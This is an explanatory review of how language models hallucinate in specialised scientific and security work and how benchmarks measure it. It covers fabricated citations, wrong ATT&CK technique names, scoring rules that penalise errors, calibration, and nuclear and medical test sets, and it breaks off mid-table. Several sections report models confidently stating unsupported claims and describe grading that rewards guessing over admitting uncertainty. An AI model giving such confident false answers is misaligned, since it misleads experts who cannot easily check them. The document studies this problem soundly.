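# Hallucination in specialised scientific and security language models, and how it is measured

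## What counts as a hallucination in specialised work

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that presents as fact something that is false or that the evidence it was supposed to rely on does not support. Researchers first used the word for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. The term then spread to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. These models produce false sentences by the same process as true ones, and in the same fluent style. Chemists, clinicians, nuclear engineers and security analysts now use language models, some of them adapted to the field, and often cannot check an answer without redoing much of the work.

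Early in 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies how to spot fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that the title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021. The reference placed the work in *Nature*, where it had never appeared, and gave an identifier that did not lead to it. A co-author of the dental article traced the reference to a suggestion from ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. The journal corrected the reference in March.

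The second case comes from threat intelligence, the information about attackers that defenders collect. Analysts label attackers' methods with numbers from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the daily work of such analysts. One model, which they do not identify, printed "T1556.004: Bypass User Account Control". The number was correct for the behaviour in question, but the name was wrong. In MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Authentication Process* (2020), T1556.004 means that an attacker has altered the operating system of a router or similar device so that a secret password always works. Bypassing User Account Control is a way to gain higher privileges on Windows and belongs to a different family of methods, MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism*. An analyst who trusted the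 name would search Windows computers instead of routers and similar devices.

In both cases most of the parts are real but the connection between them is false, which is a large part of why experts miss such errors. Naddaf and Quill analyse another invented reference in which the three authors have published together, the journal exists, and the volume fits the year, but the paper itself does not exist.

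### Factuality and faithfulness

A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with what is known about the world, such as a wrong name for the MITRE ATT&CK technique T1556.004. A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts the document the model was given or does not appear in it, even if the statement is true.

*Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive attacker groups' methods are, reports faithfulness errors in a preliminary experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4, a general-purpose model, a 2022 report on a group called Lyceum, after removing the report's own table of technique numbers. ATT&CK cites that report for eight techniques, but GPT-4 returned eleven identifiers. When the researchers asked it to justify one of them, the reply began "While the report does not specifically mention remote system discovery" and went on to describe what many backdoors do. Lyceum's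 software may well have done the same, but the report gives no evidence of it, and a defender reading the list could not tell which entries the report supports.

For newer models, the main difficulty seems to have shifted from recalling specialist facts towards judging what a given document supports. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), language models had to name the techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue shown in sandbox reports, which record what a malicious program does when it runs in isolation. A model that named the right parent technique usually named the right sub-technique too, so the models had largely learned the catalogue. Yet every model missed the same ten techniques in reports where they were present and asserted them in reports where they were not.

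The two standards can also give opposite verdicts on the same sentence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation would call that a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage. One who works on general question answering would call it correct. Their remedy is to make every evaluator state a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy *P* that settles which source wins in a conflict. Write *C(y)* for the set of claims in an output *y*, and *T* for a function that marks each claim, given the input *x*, as true, false or unknown. Then

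*y* hallucinates with respect to (*W*, *P*) if and only if there is some *c* in *C(y)* with *T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false.

A summary counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim, however much else in it is right. In one example, a summary of an article on a company's results correctly gives the revenue as $2.1 billion but says that this beat expectations, when the article says it fell short.

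A problem for specialised work is that claims with the value "unknown" do not count as hallucinations. The extra technique GPT-4 listed for Lyceum would therefore not count, unless the evaluator specifies that the report is complete and that anything it omits is false. This rule seems right for threat intelligence, because listing a technique amounts to claiming that the evidence shows it.

### Calculations, old facts and omissions

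Suppose a model is asked how many moles there are in 36 grams of water. If it correctly states that a mole of water weighs 18 grams but then answers 3, it has made a calculation error without inventing anything, and a reader can find the error by redoing the division. If it instead states that a mole weighs 12 grams and divides correctly, it also answers 3, but this time the error comes from a hallucinated weight.

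Some papers use the term more broadly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK to illustrate hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, makes logical fallacies a category of hallucination alongside factual and faithfulness errors. Liu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, separating hallucinations from errors, such as bad planning, that can occur even when a model's picture of the world is right. The narrower usage is probably more helpful for a chemist, because a calculator can correct the bad division but only a reference source can correct the 12.

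Papers disagree more sharply about whether outdated facts count as hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test set with a scoring method), gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked after the 2024 Paris games when the latest Summer Olympics took place, the model answers with Tokyo in 2021. *HalluLens* counts this as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The distinction has a practical purpose, since an outdated fact can be corrected with a newer document. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) does count what it calls confabulation as hallucination, and names missing information after a training cut-off as one cause. Under either definition, an engineer who relies on a withdrawn safety limit faces the same risk.

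An omission leaves out something that belongs in the answer. In Chen and colleagues' test, one model described WIRTE only as an attacker group linked to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang, while the experts also wanted the group's history, usual targets and tools. Nothing in the description was false, and Chen and colleagues classify sparse answers separately from hallucinations. The distinction is less clear when the user asks for a complete list. *TechniqueRAG* (2025), a system for labelling threat reports with ATT&CK techniques, often finds process injection (T1055) in a passage but misses the related Native API technique (T1106). If the user asked for all the techniques, the short list falsely implies that there are no others. In their survey, Huang and colleagues class departures from the user's instructions as faithfulness hallucinations.

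Protein designers use "hallucination" in an unrelated sense, for a deliberate design method. A program starts from a random chain of amino acids and alters it step by step until a neural network predicts that it will fold into a well-defined shape. The result is presented as a proposal to test in the laboratory, not as fact.

### An expert's judgment or the training data

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as a generated statement that carries no qualifying language and that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Qualifying language means phrases such as "could be a sign of", which show a patient that other diagnoses are possible. A statement is unverified if it has no source or if its source does not support it.

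Bang and colleagues call an output an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input. In older surveys, intrinsic errors contradicted the source document, and extrinsic errors could not be checked against it. Bang and colleagues' definitions do not require an expert or depend on whether the output is true. If a document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but is an intrinsic hallucination.

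Researchers disagree about whether factual errors count as hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces the division into factuality and faithfulness to Huang and colleagues, who count failures of either as hallucination. It traces the call to exclude factuality from the definition to Augenstein and colleagues, whom Bang and colleagues follow.

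Outsiders can seldom apply the definition by training data directly, because few developers publish what they trained on. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. When a security model is trained on a company's private records, outsiders have no such substitute for the training data, but an expert can still judge the model's output by the standard its users care about.

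Norman and colleagues' clause about qualifying language raises the question of whether a wrong answer still counts as a hallucination when the model signals doubt. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong without a warning and another 10 wrong with one, its hallucination rate is 20% under Kim and colleagues' definition and 30% if every wrong answer counts. A warning helps the reader only if the model is often wrong when it gives one, which is a matter of calibration.

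### When a doctor scores worse than the model

Norman and colleagues tried to build their own test, and its problems are instructive. They prepared 64 questions on election procedure and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the election questions and answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public material and brought in a board-certified physician only to answer them. They gave all 64 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model that was already old, and applied a set of automatic measures to both the human and the model answers.

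The main measure, the Total Hallucination Score, takes the number of fact-like claims per 100 words and subtracts references to real-world evidence and disclaimers. A higher score is supposed to mean a greater risk of hallucination. No answer contained the kind of disclaimer the score counts, so each result is just claims minus references. On elections, the expert scored 10.71 − 1.54 = 9.17 and the model 11.60 − 0.57 = 11.03, which looks sensible. On medicine, the physician had a much higher risk of hallucination than the model by this measure, scoring 14.93 − 0 = 14.93 against the model's 4.97 − 1.78 = 3.19.

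The physician had answered the way doctors talk to patients, in dense statements without sources. Asked what he would cite if he had to, he said "med school". The score counts claims that look factual, whether or not they are true, so it had measured a professional habit. Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must take part from the start of a dataset's creation, when people can still decide what a good answer looks like and what citing a source should mean.

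The conclusion is plausible, but the case study cannot separate the effect of when the expert arrived from other differences between its two halves. They also differed in subject and in how each profession uses citations, and each had only one expert. The physician's answers point to a problem with the definition. Under its "unverified" clause, a correct diagnosis without a source could count as a hallucination if the judging expert applies the clause literally.

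### How a specialised model is made

A specialised model usually begins as a base model, a general-purpose model that someone else has already trained. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the network-equipment company Cisco followed this usual route. They took Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and continued its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, on a large collection of cybersecurity writing. The resulting model, Foundation-Sec-8B, had learned the field's knowledge but could not hold a conversation. The team then fine-tuned it, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then on human preferences between responses. They deliberately kept new security facts out of fine-tuning because earlier work had suggested that teaching facts at this stage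 makes hallucination more likely.

Other security models combine the training stages differently. Primus also starts from Llama 3.1-8B, with further training on a curated collection of two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Lily is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 22,000 hand-written conversations about security and hacking. In science, BioMistral is a Mistral model that was further pretrained on biomedical papers, and ChemLLM was fine-tuned on chemistry dialogues. Meta trained Galactica, released in November 2022, on scientific text from the start instead of adapting a general-purpose model. Meta withdrew it two days after release. One of its outputs had cited an invented paper under the name of a real researcher.

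Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A search component fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, as in TechniqueRAG. A model given the right catalogue page should be able to name T1556.004 correctly, but it can still misread the page or add claims the page doesn't support. Test designers sometimes put reference material in the prompt too. In one task in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later member of Cisco's family, the prompt includes the full list of MITRE technique numbers, so a good score on that task is little evidence of what the model has memorised.

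Readers can easily lose track of whether a result concerns a general-purpose or a specialised model. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are both general-purpose, and two OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned on in-house security data. Many other security studies test only general-purpose models on specialist tasks, and their results may not hold for a specialised model like Foundation-Sec.

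### The basic statistics

Suppose a checking tool examines 100 references, of which 20 are invented and 80 are real. It flags 24, of which 16 are invented. Its precision, the share of flagged references that are invented, is 16/24, or 67%. Its recall, the share of invented references it caught, is 16/20, or 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 73%, and drops sharply if either is poor. The false positive rate, the share of real references wrongly flagged, is 8/80, or 10%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance. If two experts each mark 20 of the 100 references as invented and give the same verdict on 90, their raw agreement is 0.90. Chance alone would give 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

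A hallucination rate also needs a unit, such as the reference or the whole review. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, write six literature reviews on mental health, then tried to trace all 176 references. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched those of a publication, even when the journal or identifier was wrong. Under that rule, Cabanac's phantom *Nature* paper might count as a real reference with errors. Linardon and colleagues found 35 invented references, a rate of 20% per reference. Every review contained at least one, so the rate per review was 100%.

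## Scoring short answers, refusals and confidence

A short question with one correct answer is easy to mark because a grader only has to compare the reply with a key. Scoring a refusal is harder. If "I don't know" scores the same as an error, a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is a large part of why hallucination persists. Their argument begins at an earlier stage, with the effect of pretraining on a base model.

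### Why a base model invents facts

Recognising a true statement ought to be easier than producing one, and Kalai and colleagues turn that intuition into a bound. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of false ones picked at random, and asks a program to sort them. Any language model can do the sorting. It accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. If the training text contains no errors, then

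*error rate* ≥ 2 × *sorting error* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and in the training text.

To prove the bound, let *f* be the share of false statements that the sorter wrongly accepts. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model produces one of them at least *f* of the time. Let *g* be the share of the training text that the sorter wrongly rejects. If *δ* is zero, the model produces rejected statements *g* of the time. Each of those has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid rejected statements make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, and the rest of the rejected statements must be false. The sorting error is (*f* + *g*)/2, so adding the two kinds of false output gives the bound.

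A person's birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. For someone the training text never mentioned, no pattern separates the right date from the others. The sorter therefore does little better than chance, and a model that names a date is almost certain to be wrong.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed by counting the items that appear exactly once. If 1,000 statements about birthdays include 200 about people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people who have not appeared at all. A base model that answers as readily as its training text did will guess at those birthdays, so its error rate should be at least about 20%. The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once, which are counted only to estimate how many it never saw.

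The full theorem adds corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

*error rate* ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. Put in *s* = 0.20, *m* = 364 and *δ* = 0. With a million examples the floor is only 7.7%, and with a hundred million it is 18%. The 20% figure is therefore a limit for very large training sets.

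The bound also depends on *δ* being small. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches its training text poorly, so its *δ* is large. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model that put too much or too little probability above the threshold could improve its predictions by simply rescaling those probabilities. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that answers questions from a fixed table, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

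Much specialist knowledge is arbitrary in the same way as birthdays. A model cannot work out a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number of a known software vulnerability, from a description of the flaw, so reasoning will not recover an identifier that was missing from the training text. A better model can, however, remove errors in tasks that have a pattern. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the count right.

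### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers could in principle teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but right-or-wrong grading favours guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at all 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70 while making 30 false statements. Guessing gives a higher expected score whatever the model believes about the answer, because a guess has some chance of earning a point and a refusal has none.

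Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, but a refusal may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests will not help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

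Their remedy is to penalise errors and to announce the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a stated confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. If a model is 95% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At 90% the expected score is 0, and at 80% it is −1. Under this rule, the cautious model above scores 60 points and the guesser scores 70 − 30 × 9 = −200.

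Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Examples include India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The less familiar part of the proposal is that each question should state its confidence threshold. When a test hides the penalty, supporters of a bold model and of a cautious one can each argue that a different trade-off would have been fairer. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can be best at every setting by answering whenever its confidence is high enough and declining otherwise. An evaluator can check this by repeating the test with different thresholds and comparing how often the model answers and errs.

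### How far the argument goes

Kalai and colleagues argue that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because searches sometimes fail and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when they do. Answering "I don't know" is also useful when a search finds conflicting documents. Their argument is sound, but it implies that the statistical floor matters less for models with good search tools than for models that answer from memory.

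A harder problem is that Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. Their argument shows that a model trained to maximise a right-or-wrong score should guess, but not how much of the hallucination in released models comes from that pressure.

The choice of threshold is also open to dispute. Ideally the penalty for an error would match the harm it does, but harm varies with the user and the task. Kalai and colleagues consider such tailoring impractical for general benchmarks, and accept thresholds that may be arbitrary as long as they are explicit. A specialist test could probably match penalties to harm more closely, because people who run a reactor or a hospital ward already have some idea of how much worse a wrong value is than no value.

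Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes are too few. Their scheme treats a slightly wrong number and a dangerous one alike, and has no category for hedged answers or requests for clarification. It counts a long text as a failure if it contains one false statement, much as Liu and colleagues' definition does. The scheme also assumes that the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. If a model assigns its answers 95% confidence but only 70% are right, it will answer under the 0.9 threshold and lose an average of two points per question.

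### What AA-Omniscience measures

One widely reported test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalises errors. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, engineering and software. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. The models under test are general-purpose and have no search tools. They are told that if they do not know, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

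Another language model then sorts each reply into one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model is not certain without a reliable source counts as not attempted. A hedged guess can also avoid a penalty. If a model says it does not know who devised a thought experiment but names two candidates, the grader is instructed to treat the question as not attempted. The instructions are stricter about identifiers, so the grader marks "1.5" wrong when the correct software version is "1.5.0".

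Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Then

*net score* = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

*hallucination rate* = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' threshold of *t* = 0.5, although the model's instructions do not mention this. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or a refusal.

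In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. These rounded figures imply that it answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrongly. Its accuracy leaves 21% of questions not answered correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%, though rounding alone could put the true value anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had a hallucination rate of 4%.

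A small model can achieve a low rate by refusing nearly every question, so a low rate does not mean that a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate also does not mean that it gives false answers more than half the time. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with an invented small model and a program that always refuses, for 100 questions each. The last column ignores partially correct answers.

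| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or refused | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (derived from rounded scores) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 13% |
| Invented small model | 4 | 8 | 88 | 8% | −4 | 67% |
| Program that always refuses | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | none given |

An engineer deciding whether to trust an answer needs the last column, which shows how reliable each model's definite answers are. The small model has a much lower hallucination rate, but two out of three of its definite answers are wrong. The published rate describes how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, which helps in judging whether it will call a search tool when it needs one.

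The hallucination rate can rise while wrong answers become rarer. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported a best net score of 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 31% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 49%. A year later, the leading model answered 12% of questions wrongly but had a higher hallucination rate. The two sets of questions differ, but wrong answers fell even though the newer set is harder, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

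Jackson and colleagues noticed that a program that refused every question would have ranked fourth among their 36 models, and they suggest halving the penalty for errors in a future version. Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, that would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above one third, which is the wrong direction for specialist use. At the penalty of 9 points for *t* = 0.9, Claude Fable 5.2's derived figures would give 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than refusing everything. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody told the model to answer only when 90% sure, but it shows how much a ranking depends on the penalty for errors.

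The current scores also complicate the argument about leaderboards, because developers all face the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, yet their models range from 4% to well over 50% on this measure. Evidently a developer can train a model to refuse without waiting for other benchmarks to change, though a public test that penalises errors may have encouraged this.

### Measuring confidence

AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answers. A finer test measures how confident the model is and compares that with how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A language model's confidence can be measured as the probability it assigns to its answer, a percentage it states, or the agreement among its answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

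Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

*ECE* = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*n*) × |*accuracy<sub>b</sub>* − *confidence<sub>b</sub>*|,

where group *b* holds *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *n* answers. The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the confidence in an answer and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

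For example, a model might answer ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence. If it gets four of the first five right and two of the second five, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the first group contributes 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 and the second contributes 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. The score is the average over all ten answers, 0.225.

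Suppose another model gives the same ten answers but reports 60% confidence in each. Six are right, so its ECE is a perfect 0. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. The second model's confidence is accurate on average but useless for deciding which answers to check. Only the Brier score reflects this, so an evaluator should report both.

Training after pretraining can worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy and that calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. A specialised model usually goes through similar training, so it may not be as well calibrated as its base model.

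### Two tests of nuclear knowledge

Specialist benchmarks often leave out both refusals and confidence. For *Nuclear QA*, Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) had experts write 100 questions on nuclear science from scratch, 75 with short answers and 25 open-ended. Examples include how many neutrons a uranium-238 atom contains and why some reactor designs use poison rods. The researchers distrusted automatic marking because text matching might give half credit to "H" as the symbol for helium, and a tolerance for small numerical differences might accept 7.99 as the atomic number of oxygen, which must be a whole number.

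An expert therefore graded every reply 5 for correct, 4 for partially correct, 3 for incorrect but related, 2 for unrelated but still about nuclear matters, or 1 for nonsensical or off the subject. Llama 2, a general-purpose model, got 27 questions fully right, while Galactica, the model trained on scientific text from the start, got 16. Galactica's version had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against Llama 2's 7 billion, so the result is weak evidence about the value of scientific training.

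The grades also show that a sensible scale for measuring knowledge can be a poor measure of hallucination. Flan-T5, another general-purpose model, had the highest average, 3.09, with only 13 correct answers. Half of its replies were incorrect but related, and each of those earned 3 points. Llama 2 averaged 2.90 because 32 of its replies were nonsense. An engineer would notice most nonsense at once but might well believe a related wrong answer. Acharya and colleagues saw that the average was misleading and ranked the models by correct answers instead. The scale has no grade for a refusal, so a model would have gained nothing by answering "I don't know".

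*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), the larger successor from Los Alamos National Laboratory, has 1,239 questions built around a nuclear engineering textbook. Experts wrote some of the 750 yes-or-no questions, and Llama 3 70B generated the rest. The model also generated the 283 verbal questions, and people screened the questions it produced. The 206 numeric questions came from the textbook's exercises. The researchers tested nine general-purpose models, and the table gives the accuracy of six, averaged over three runs.

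| Model | Yes or no | Numeric | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7% | 47.1% | 48.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 3.1% | 51.6% |

In Yuchi and colleagues' figures, six of the nine models scored highest on the verbal questions, one of them by a negligible margin. This contradicts their statement that most models did best on the yes-or-no questions, which they take as a sign that factual recall is fairly mature. Guessing also inflates the yes-or-no scores. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would be expected to score 80%, about the same as the best models here.

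A yes-or-no reply must match the key, and a numeric reply must fall within 15% of it. One question asks how many kilograms of natural uranium are needed to make enriched fuel containing one kilogram of uranium-235. The answer in the key is 200, so anything from 170 to 230 passes. A 15% margin is reasonable for an estimate, but under the same rule 7 would also pass as the atomic number of oxygen, an answer that Acharya and colleagues singled out as clearly wrong.

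For verbal replies, a language model compares the answer with the key and prints "correct" or "incorrect". The published prompt contains the two answers but not the question, and it requires at least some shared wording, so the model could mark a valid synonym incorrect. The accompanying code specifies GPT-J-6B, a small model from 2021, as the judge. Yuchi and colleagues say future work should compare the automatic verdicts with those of experts.

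None of the three scores separates refusals from errors. The published code for numeric questions marks a reply as wrong if it cannot read it as a number, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false value. Mistral 7B scored below chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that many of its failures were about format. The numeric instructions also forbid the model to show any reasoning, and a wrong answer may come from a calculation error instead of an invented fact. GPT-5.4's 28% failure rate on numeric questions is therefore an upper limit on its hallucination rate per question, and the true rate could be much lower.

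A small change to the scoring would make the benchmark far more informative. The researchers could allow "I don't know", count it separately and deduct one point for each wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Random guessing would then score zero on average, so the model that knew 60% of the answers would score about 60 whether it guessed the rest or declined to answer them.

### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

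Developers also publish hallucination rates from internal tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The copies from 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. Eastern time gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%. In the copy from 5:20 p.m., Astra's rate was 2%, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the following evening, both original figures were back.

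OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run, and that its corrections were meant to give the best estimate. A shift of about two points, though small by that standard, changed how the models compared. Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra on the original figures and 4.7 times as often on the temporary ones.

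Whether chance could explain the change depends on the size of the test. If it had 240 items, 4.2% would be ten errors and 2% about five. The 95% margin around 4.2% would be about 2.5 points either way, so both figures could easily come from the same model. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and chance could not plausibly explain the change. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, gave barely any details of the test and left out the number of items.

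It is unclear what the 4.2% is a share of. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure under alignment as an "internal hallucination benchmark". Elsewhere it describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of a model's misleading claims about its own abilities, and reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make them. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is about three, the two may be the same test. If so, the figure would not measure how often Astra gets facts wrong.

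OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual errors based on conversations in which people had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. The test measures the share of new responses that contain any error and the share that repeat the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

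## Checking long scientific answers claim by claim

Counting the responses that contain any error gives a page with one wrong date the same score as a page that is wrong throughout. Even single sentences often mix true and false statements. When Min, Krishna and colleagues had people check biographies written by ChatGPT for *FActScore* (2023), 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. They therefore scored atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. Many later tests of long answers use the same basic procedure: split the text into claims, keep those worth checking, retrieve evidence, judge each claim and combine the verdicts.

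### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a general-purpose model answers a question about a diabetes drug with this invented paragraph:

> Metformin is a widely used drug for type 2 diabetes, usually taken as tablets. It lowers blood sugar partly by blocking complex I, an enzyme in the cell's mitochondria, which makes the liver release less glucose. Taken alone, it rarely causes low blood sugar, though it often causes diarrhoea. The kidneys remove it unchanged, so doctors avoid it when kidney function is severely reduced. Long-term use can lower vitamin B12. American regulators approved it in 1984, and a 2019 review confirmed its safety. It is a wonderfully simple drug.

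A language model splits the paragraph into claims. FActScore gives the model one sentence at a time, which can produce claims like "It often causes diarrhoea" that don't identify "it". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also supplies up to three sentences before and one after, so that the model can replace "it" with "metformin". Splitting ordinary prose is now fairly dependable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense on their own.

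The next step removes anything not worth checking. VeriScore keeps only claims about a specific event or state, so it would drop "a wonderfully simple drug". FActScore would probably keep the remark and count it against the model. *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, requires proof of values, counts and comparisons but accepts explanations unless the evidence contradicts them, so it might not require proof that metformin blocks complex I. This rule makes sense if the evidence is a table showing which drug worked best, but not if the reader asked how metformin works.

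For evidence, FActScore retrieves five passages from Wikipedia. VeriScore enters each claim into Google and keeps the title, link and short extract of up to ten results. A second language model, the judge, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The verdicts for the metformin paragraph might look like this:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Metformin is a widely used drug for type 2 diabetes | Supported |
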